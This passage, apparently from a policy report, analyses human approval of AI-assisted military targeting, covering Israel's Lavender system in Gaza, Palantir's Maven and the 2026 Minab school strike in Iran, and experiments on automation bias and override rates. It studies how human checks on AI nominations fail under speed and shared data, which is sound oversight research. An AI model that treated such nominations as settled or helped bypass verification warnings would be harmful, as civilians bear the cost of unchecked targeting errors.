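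*Verification.* Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, so a crew under fire is required to do less than a planning staff. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Officers considering a strike on a junior militant asleep at home had no such deadline. According to B., the pressure came from superiors who shouted for more targets. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 100 analysts 37 ten-hour days. That is a lot of work but not obviously impossible, although another officer argued that an army at war has no time to examine every junior target. If officers had the raw intelligence and the army told them they need not look at it, it is hard to see how they did everything feasible.

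If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one. The law sets no percentage for how much doubt is enough, and some governments hold that only substantial doubt counts, since intelligence is never certain. Using a list that is 90% accurate does not automatically break the rule, because human analysts also make mistakes and nobody has published their error rate. But the duty applies to each person, and an officer cannot tell from a list's average accuracy whether a particular man was listed by mistake. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court called for thoroughly verified information about a suspect's identity and activity, and for careful verification in cases of doubt.

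The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A fighter may be a lawful target at home, but his family's deaths count in this calculation. A fixed limit on civilian deaths cannot replace the calculation, because the advantage of killing a foot soldier differs from that of killing a brigade commander. A limit can lawfully determine who must approve a strike, which is how the Israeli military explains its own numbers. American forces used limits in this way against the Islamic State group. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of that campaign, said he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero.

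The approving officer's handling of proposals under the limit therefore matters a great deal. A. said that officers could bomb any junior militant with up to 20 civilian deaths "even without special permission", and that proportionality "did not exist" in practice. The military says it weighed every strike individually. The error rate also matters, because when the man on the list is not a fighter, his death brings no military advantage and everyone killed in the house is a civilian. A commander who loosens the threshold without lowering the casualty limit makes both problems worse.

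The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm when they choose weapons and methods, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Striking at night, when families are at home, and using unguided bombs both raise the expected harm. The Israeli military replies that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided and that its aircraft can drop unguided bombs accurately. CNN reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45% of the air-dropped munitions were unguided. Both claims can be true, and neither shows which bombs the air force used on junior targets.

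Locations from tracking software also need to be verified, because a phone can be at home when its owner is not. A soldier in *NAZA*, quoted by Great Reporter, recalled a strike on an apartment after the targeted man had gone out without his phone. The man's two young daughters were inside, and the soldier said that both died. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza to help determine whom or what to attack, and when, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

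### Did the machine decide, or did commanders?

Even if the officers' account is right, a human was still in the loop under the do-nothing test, because no bomb would have fallen on a house if the officer had ignored the alert. The military relies heavily on this point in its statements, but the officers never denied it.

They claim that the approval made no difference to who died. If Lavender had produced a different list, B. would have approved those names instead, provided that the voices were male. On his account, then, the software settled which men the air force would try to kill. Automation bias may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain what happened, because the officers said the army had in effect told them to treat a nomination as an order.

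David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, took the opposite view in The National (2024), that commanders made the decisions. He warned against jumping to conclusions when Israel had given no independent access to its system, and said that if things were going wrong, it was because "human beings have the wrong rules". Kahn and colleagues lean the same way. The officers' testimony supports this view more than the headlines about a killing machine suggest. People decided to make every Hamas fighter a target regardless of rank, to accept a list that was 90% right, to lower the threshold when names ran out, to strike homes and to allow 15 or 20 civilian deaths. Under the pre-war rules, which reserved strikes on family homes for senior commanders, the same software would have put far fewer people on the list.

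These readings concern different decisions. Policy determined how many people the military would target, what kinds of people, and how much harm to others it would accept, while the software picked the individuals. Commanders are responsible for the policy, regardless of who is responsible for each name on the list.

The second reading underrates the software in one respect. In earlier wars, officers had to cross-check at length before approving a single human target, which limited the list to a few dozen people. In 2014, commanders could have ordered the air force to bomb every junior militant at home, but B. said Israel did not routinely track junior operatives and did not know who they were. The commander of Unit 8200 had described people as a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Removing that bottleneck allowed the military to apply permissive rules to tens of thousands of people,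 though it did not make the rules permissive.

If the officers' account is right, the choice of particular targets in the early weeks came close to Blanchard and Bruun's description of an autonomous weapon. The military says an analyst made a case against each person from the underlying sources, which would make Lavender ordinary decision support. The Israeli military has not published records of how long officers spent on each name, how many names they rejected and when the threshold changed. Those records would do much to show which account is right.

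## Maven and the Iran war of 2026: human approval at high speed

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners prepared the strikes with the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir. American forces hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, a target that had reportedly gone past intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders without any of them stopping it. In Gaza, by contrast, an officer who used Lavender recalled spending about 20 seconds on a name, largely alone.

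### How a detection becomes a target

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme that used image-recognition software to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System grew out of it and now covers most of the steps from raw data to an order.

The system first gathers data in one place. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, including satellite images and radar. Image-recognition models search this data for objects such as tanks and ships. On the user's map, yellow boxes mark possible targets, while blue boxes mark friendly forces and places that nobody may strike. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, puts the accuracy of the object recognition at roughly 60%. Accuracy depends heavily on the object and the weather, and this figure does not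 measure whether the software can tell what people use a building for.

A user can then nominate a detection as a possible target, which Maven moves into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026, according to Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Stanley said that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Other parts of Maven rank targets and recommend which aircraft and munition to use. A person is in the loop because operators approve or reject a target on the screen, and Maven can send an approval straight to a weapon system.

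Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven at the start of the war, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over limits on its use. Several people familiar with the operations told Lyngaas that tools like Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. A New York Times report, which the Oman Observer carried as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, says that Claude "does not directly create targets". These accounts could both be right. A model might pick out the few reports among thousands that point to a site, and an analyst might then enter that site as a target. The model would not have created the target, but it would have influenced which sites the analyst considered.

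### Targets per day, staff and time

In Afghanistan around 2010, the military's ability to gather and analyse data limited how many targets it could find. General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said the command later built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". His successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, used that system against Iran. The number of targets Maven could process, as distinct from the number struck, reportedly rose from fewer than 100 a day to about 1,000 with image recognition, and to about 5,000 with language models.

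Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that, in exercises, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to pursue or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each person would have about 72 seconds per decision.

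The Pentagon has published no such figures for Iran. The rate of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked in parallel and started before the war. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* is the best available account of the preparation, and summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's investigation. Officials told Bloomberg that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and that staff then had a matter of days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

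Faster software doesn't necessarily reduce the need for reviewers. Lyngaas notes that the military needed more people to review and approve potential targets because it had more data. If commanders use the software to lengthen the target list without adding reviewers, each target gets less attention.

### The strike on the school in Minab

At least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first morning of the war. Officials told Bloomberg there were two. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's compound. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, shows that a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between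 mid-2015 and early 2016 and says a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.

Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168 dead in total, the same number that state media gave for children alone. In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 and Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* at least 175. Bloomberg later reported 123 dead children. A UN-backed fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, which is probably the best figure to use, since the mission belongs to neither side and had months to check.

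The error seems to have begun with an old record in American databases, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains targeting data, had not historically made Iran's navy a top priority, according to the Oman Observer. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with newer imagery or data from another agency. Bloomberg reported that one analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

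According to CNN's sources, as summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify outdated intelligence. Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed such alerts for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

Officials cited by Bloomberg instead describe a chain of reviewers who were highly confident that the site was military. Both accounts could be true if commanders saw the warnings as paperwork. An alert that a record is old does not show that the building is now a school, and someone already sure of the target may see no reason to look again. But reviewers who never saw a warning had much less reason to doubt the record than commanders who chose to override one. The unpublished investigation should be able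 to show who saw which warnings.

### An investigation that nobody outside can read

The military knew quickly that it had probably hit the school. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review after a strike, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen's sources said commanders did not order the third stage, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, study all the relevant intelligence. One American official disputed that this was a lapse, saying the Pentagon's independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

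A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted findings in April. Central Command then held on to the report, according to members of Congress. The same official said the report was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days. President Trump told Fox News that month that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about its contents therefore comes from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to blame a database, software or a rival office.

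Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in the town of Lamerd. Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

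The argument about precautions is strong whatever the software did. The target was a building that had stood for years, and the deadline came largely from the American decision about when to attack and how many sites to strike at once. The planners were not reacting to an apparent attack, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was.

### What is known about AI's part

American forces used AI to prepare targets for the campaign, and Maven was part of the process that led to the strike on the school in Minab. No public evidence shows that any system launched a missile without human approval. The classification that made the school a target was years old, so it did not originate with Maven.

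It is less clear what Maven did with that record. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the site as a target. The New Indian Express says the site was already classified as military when it entered the process, and that Maven then helped to prioritise it. Both may be describing the same step, since software that ranks the entries in a database is in some sense recommending the highest-ranked ones. Nobody has published the ranking, what the reviewers saw on their screens, or evidence that Claude handled the Minab file. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school and whether a human had verified it.

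In the most specific criticism of the software, officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and assumed it would flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports Palantir's reply that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

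Palantir has a good case about where the error came from, but this doesn't fully answer the criticism, because software can work as designed while its users believe it does more. The officer who readied the Patriot launchers in April 2003 was similarly mistaken about what the battery would do. If staff thought Maven had checked the age of the intelligence, they had a reason not to check it themselves. This would be an unusual kind of automation bias, since they would have been trusting a check that Maven never made.

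### "AI is not making lethal decisions"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions", and said that "AI is not making lethal decisions". On the public evidence about Iran, this is true in the sense that people approved the strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had also made the final decision on Minab.

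On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, heard testimony that an approval button does not prove human control. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. The witnesses' argument was about approval in general and does not depend on inside knowledge of Maven.

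Hegseth's and the witnesses' statements are compatible, because he described who makes the final decision and they asked whether that decision could have been different. Approval adds a check only if the person giving it could have noticed a bad target and rejected it. Speed can remove that possibility while the form, the signature and the legal responsibility stay the same.

Speed most obviously affects human approval by cutting the time for each target. A reviewer with only a minute can read what is on the screen but can't order a new satellite image, call the analyst who wrote the entry or search a public map, as a reviewer with an hour could. If the screen shows a confident label, the rushed reviewer will usually agree with it.

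Speed also makes reviews less independent. Suppose that each of five reviewers would miss a wrong classification half the time. If they check it separately, using different sources, about 3% of the errors get past all five. If all five read the same database entry and nothing else, none of them can see the error, so every wrongly classified target gets through and the five approvals add no protection. Bloomberg's account of Minab resembles the second case. The reviewers included imagery specialists, who might have been expected to notice a playground, but the investigators also blamed dated imagery.

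A third effect is that people rely on one another's checks. A lawyer assumes the intelligence staff have confirmed what the building is, the intelligence staff assume the software would have flagged an old record, and the commander sees that everyone has agreed. Each may be doing the job as written. With a few targets a week, somebody is likely to ask an awkward question anyway, but a thousand targets in a few days leave little time for that.

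More time would have helped the Minab reviewers if they had used it to look at the site, but not if they had spent it rereading the same entry.

### Which records would settle it

Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that an investigation would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI system involved. Nobody can answer that from the approval alone. The following records would help, and software could keep most of them automatically.

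| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| How long each reviewer had the target file open, and which sources they opened | Whether anyone looked beyond the database entry |
| The age of the newest image and report at the time of approval | Whether staff verified old data as they were supposed to |
| Each warning, who dismissed it and the reason given | Whether people judged warnings one at a time or cleared them in bulk |
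| Rejections at each stage of review, including of planted errors | Whether reviewers could recognise a bad target |
| Who or what first proposed the target, and the software version | What part AI played |

Planted errors would make the override rate easier to interpret. In an exercise, a commander could add 20 known civilian sites to a list of 1,000 targets and count how many the reviewers caught. A low override rate on real targets would be reassuring if they caught 18 of the planted sites, but not if they caught two.

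The military probably does not keep all these records. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the Pentagon, when asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI was used. Joe Chapa, a researcher in applied ethics, raised the related issue of auditability at the September hearing, as Oliverio reported. If an armed force cannot say afterwards whether it used AI in a strike, its assurance that humans made the decision is very hard to test.

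### Could more automation have saved the school?

Minab also strengthens the case made by targeting experts who want more automated checking. Satellite images, Google Earth and an analyst's note from 2019 already showed that the site had changed. People failed to connect this evidence to the target record, and software is good at connecting records. A program could compare the age of every entry with the newest imagery, look for a school on public maps and search unconnected databases for notes about the same coordinates. It would check every target equally thoroughly, even when there were thousands. Even HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a Dutch policy note mainly about the dangers of decision-support in targeting, accepts that such tools can help to prevent violations of humanitarian law.

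After the Minab strike, Palantir built tools to "re-review underlying intelligence" and look for factors that would disqualify a target, a source told Bloomberg. These tools would probably have had a good chance of catching the error, though no independent test results are public.

CNN's reporting is the main problem for this view. If alerts about old data already existed and commanders bypassed them, then the process lacked someone willing to act on a warning. Adding alerts could make things worse, because when most of the records on a list are old, most targets carry a warning and people learn to click past it.

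The do-nothing test is as useful for warnings as for weapons. If a target stays on the list after a warning, a busy staff can ignore the alert without consequence. A better design would take the target off the list until a named officer explains why it should return, so that the people at the site are protected if nobody responds.

This need not delay a whole campaign. In a hypothetical case, 400 of 1,000 targets have stale records, and an analyst needs two hours to recheck each one. The 800 hours of work would take 80 analysts one ten-hour day. Commanders could strike the other 600 targets first. They would lose some surprise, which has military value on the first day of a war, but fixed buildings would still be there the next day. The stronger objection is that commanders in a hurry can switch off a blocking check or order someone to sign for every target, so the design works only if they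 accept the delay.

### The people whose job was to look for civilians

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The effort was meant to place specialists in targeting teams to look for risks to civilians. By the start of the Iran war the Pentagon had cut it by about 90%, current and former staff told ProPublica (*Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*, 2026). At Central Command the team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg, and no one on it reviewed the Minab site.

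A full team might also have missed the school if it had relied on the same database. But a civilian-harm specialist would have started by asking who might be at the site on a Saturday morning, which is a school day in Iran, while most reviewers were asking whether it was still a valid military target.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026), published in May, found that the Pentagon had made progress on the programme until 2025, for instance by creating a steering committee and the centre, as Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. After February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary proposed major changes. Hegseth never announced a decision on them, but the department ended funding and in effect began shutting down parts of the plan.

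The law requires the centre to exist. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, the Pentagon sent Congress a repeal proposal in May 2025, and Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leaders that defunding the programme without repeal broke the law. In July, ten Democratic lawmakers wrote that the administration had "potentially" violated federal law by doing so, and asked why the Pentagon had not cooperated with the inspector general. The Pentagon said it would answer the lawmakers directly.

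One military argument for cutting the programme is that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency may not be useful against an opponent like China, where the pace and scale would be far greater. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, raises this doubt, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. According to the plan itself, it can work at any scale. Deptula's point has some force for mobile targets in a fast-moving war, but less for a building that planners listed before the first strike.

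Some critics think the inspector general's report is too mild. Just Security notes that the office started the evaluation in late 2024 and completed it after the Trump administration had dismissed the inspector general. It adds that his successor's ties to the administration have raised doubts about the office's independence. The Intercept (2026) reports that a former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

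The cuts also make it harder for the military to learn about its mistakes. The inspector general found that the Pentagon had stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm. On the day the inspector general's report came out, the commander overseeing the Iran war said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept pointed out that the database could have been used to corroborate them.

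## What experiments show about human approval

Officials say that people approved the American strikes on Iran, and the school in Minab shows that approval can fail to catch an error. It is hard to learn from a war how often approval fails, but psychologists can test this more directly by giving people advice they know to be wrong and counting how many follow it.

Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's bad advice. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment. The crew of the USS Vincennes did something like this in 1988 when they disregarded a correct reading from their combat system. Experiments have to measure both errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything shows no automation bias.

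### Identifying aircraft in nine countries and at West Point

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds. In most of these, they answered, received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training.

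Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a progression from distrust to overconfidence to a balanced view. The switching rate alone can't establish that, because half the advice was right and a person who rarely switches may be stubborn. They have better evidence for people who had done badly during practice. In that group, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as knowledge and experience of AI increased.

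The earlier study tested members of the public, so in May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public group.

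Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the trials they counted, and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. These figures probably overstate aversion, because only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so both groups would have had to reject more than 80% of it. Each cadet played five easy rounds, and four in nine rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 524 trials, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues counted. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, so there was no advice to reject. Similarly, the rates of being misled by wrong advice are probably too low, since someone who was already wrong could not be misled.

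Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in AI may have helped, but when they accounted for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, being a cadet was the only significant predictor of who followed wrong advice. Motivation, general military training or the three years between the two surveys could explain that result. The cadets were volunteers who received a small course credit, and they had not yet commanded anyone. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they leave mid-career and senior officers to future research.

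### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 students in a laboratory and then 423 American adults online. To remind participants what was at stake, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Each participant then played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 sites. At each site, eight aerial photographs appeared for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave advice, which the researchers had made worthless, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

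The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58% of the time and the online participants 67% of the time. When it agreed, about 98% or more kept their answer. Decisions about whether to fire changed about as often as the identifications did.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
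| Final answers that would have been right if everyone had ignored the robot | about 72% | about 65% |
| Final answers that would have been right if everyone had obeyed it | about 28% | about 35% |

The last two rows follow from the design, which allowed only two possible answers. A robot that disagreed at random with someone who was right 65% of the time was therefore right in only 35% of those disagreements. The online participants were much closer to complete obedience than to independence.

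As Holbrook and colleagues say, the task does not resemble military target identification. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was useless. Students who reversed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who kept it, and it is reasonable to seek and follow a second opinion when unsure. Still, the robot had told them it could be wrong, and a real targeting officer may also not learn for months whether a nomination was right.

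The difference from the cadets' results is large, even allowing for the different ways of counting. One likely reason is that the cadets could check an aircraft's features against a guide, while participants in the drone task had to decide after the evidence was removed. No experiment here isolates the effect of that difference, but the explanation fits Bloomberg's report on Minab, where reviewers relying on a dated record had little evidence with which to check the classification on their screens.

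### When people and machines do better together

The result of a single experiment depends heavily on its task. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. Because the experiments used different scoring, they expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores usually vary.

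On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. This gap was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options, as someone does when approving or rejecting a nomination.

For oversight, it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task, which the averages don't show. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others that used an AI with 73% accuracy on two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with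 the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

Relying on human approval is awkward because agencies often buy software for tasks that their staff do badly or too slowly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that the people whose imperfections the system was meant to overcome then oversee it.

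However, a reviewer need not repeat the machine's whole task. An analyst who can't search millions of phone records may still be better than software at noticing that a building has a playground. Vaccaro and colleagues think the experiments would have had better results if the AI had done only the parts it was clearly better at. Only three of the experiments divided the work that way. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but too uncertain to rule out zero effect.

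The pooled experiments varied widely and may not represent how organisations use AI outside the laboratory. None is more recent than mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about current language models. Newer work could follow a medical trial described in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, in which nine cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected heart-muscle disease, with and without a language model's help. A comparable trial for targeting would give trained analysts the same files with and without a model's summary, and some of the summaries would be wrong.

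### What changes how much people defer

*Experience and training.* The West Point results are encouraging, but earlier work is less so. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a review that found automation bias persisting after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Experience with a good machine can even make the problem worse, because reviewing a list that is right 90% of the time mostly gives people practice in agreeing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

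In the nine-country study, people with an AI adviser switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had a shorter time limit and a more obscured aircraft, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone. The limit also fell only from ten seconds to seven, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a reviewer has 20 seconds, as one officer recalled of Gaza, instead of an hour.

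Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores had a significant effect on the performance of people working with AI. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. An explanation can make an output more persuasive without giving the reviewer any independent evidence about it.

Holbrook and colleagues compared a talking humanoid robot with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box. People reversed their answer in 68% of disagreements with the humanoid and 65% with the text box, so most of the effect did not depend on a human-like appearance. Wording may matter too. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a target-identification experiment, participants distrusted a software agent most when it said what it "thinks" a target is, and less when it reported that it had marked the target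 and asked for consent. The paper suggests that the first wording may prompt people to ask why, while the second is easier to take at face value. If that is right, software that presents a target nomination as finished work may discourage the questions people are supposed to ask before approving it.

Most of Holbrook and colleagues' participants deferred to the AI's advice even though they had recorded their own view first, which should have given them something to defend. The aircraft experiments also asked for a first answer, so none of these studies measures how much worse people might do without one. Most real reviewers are worse placed than these participants, because they first learn of a person or building through a nomination. Holbrook and colleagues recommend requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca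 and others in which such measures reduced overtrust, though its task was planning healthy meals.

### Why the override rate is not enough

Suppose software nominates 1,000 people and 100 of them should not be on the list. A reviewer skilled enough to catch 80% of these errors, rather than 20%, would cut the number of people wrongly approved from 80 to 20.

An agency cannot tell which kind of reviewer it has from the override rate alone. The three hypothetical reviewers below all reject 100 of the 1,000 nominations.

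| | Careful reviewer | Weak reviewer | Reviewer who rejects every tenth name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations rejected | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Correct nominations rejected | 20 | 80 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong nominations approved | 20 | 80 | 90 |
| Share of approved nominations that are wrong | 2.2% | 8.9% | 10% |

If the errors are spread evenly through the list, the third reviewer does not lower the error rate. One name in ten is wrong both before and after the review, but the agency can truthfully report that a human rejected 100 nominations.

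The override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct nominations that the reviewer rejects. The agency knows the override rate but not *e*, *c* or *f*. The careful reviewer has a *c* of 80% and an *f* of about 2%, while the weak reviewer has a *c* of 20% and an *f* of about 9%.

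The agency can measure *c* by planting errors, and it doesn't need many. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% will find at least 12 about 99 times in 100, while one whose rate is 20% will almost never find more than eight. To measure *f*, the agency must also plant cases that it has thoroughly confirmed and see how many the reviewer rejects. Otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by refusing everything. The planted errors have to resemble real mistakes, and the test works best when reviewers can't tell they are being tested. If Lyell and Coiera's finding carries over to targeting, occasional planted errors might also keep reviewers more alert by making the list less consistently correct.

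A second team could re-examine a random sample of real cases without seeing the first decisions. The sample has to include rejected nominations as well as approved ones, so that agencies can estimate how many rejections were mistaken. The second team also needs its own sources. Agencies could also log a reviewer's judgment before and after the reviewer sees the machine's nomination, as the experiments did. That would show how often the machine changed the reviewer's mind, which can't be determined from the approval or override rate.

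### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Green, writing about courts, welfare offices and other civilian agencies, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that people be able to override the machine, and some require "meaningful" oversight. His first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, which he argues most research shows. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the result worse. American judges, for example, have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

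Green's second objection is that if oversight doesn't catch errors but everyone assumes it does, requiring it makes a faulty system easier to adopt. Some official guidance warns that a reviewer who agrees with an algorithm too often may not be exercising real oversight. Green replies that if officials distrust an algorithm so much that they expect frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. The reviewer who rejects every tenth name supports his point, since that reviewer would satisfy a demand for disagreement without protecting anyone.

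Green's main legal example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning unstable. There is no reason to use a score that may only accompany a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, but a score that is supposed to improve sentences must change some of them, so its errors can change sentences too.

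He adds that oversight rules shift blame from the officials and vendors who design a system to the front-line worker who approves its output. The Army board arguably shifted blame in this way when it recommended reprimanding the Patriot's tactical director.

The meta-analysis supports part of Green's first objection. Where an algorithm was better than the people overseeing it, their involvement tended to make results worse. But people improved on the algorithm where they were good at the task. Green also mentions an exception to the general pattern, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. So the evidence is a reason not to assume that oversight works, but it does not show that oversight cannot work.

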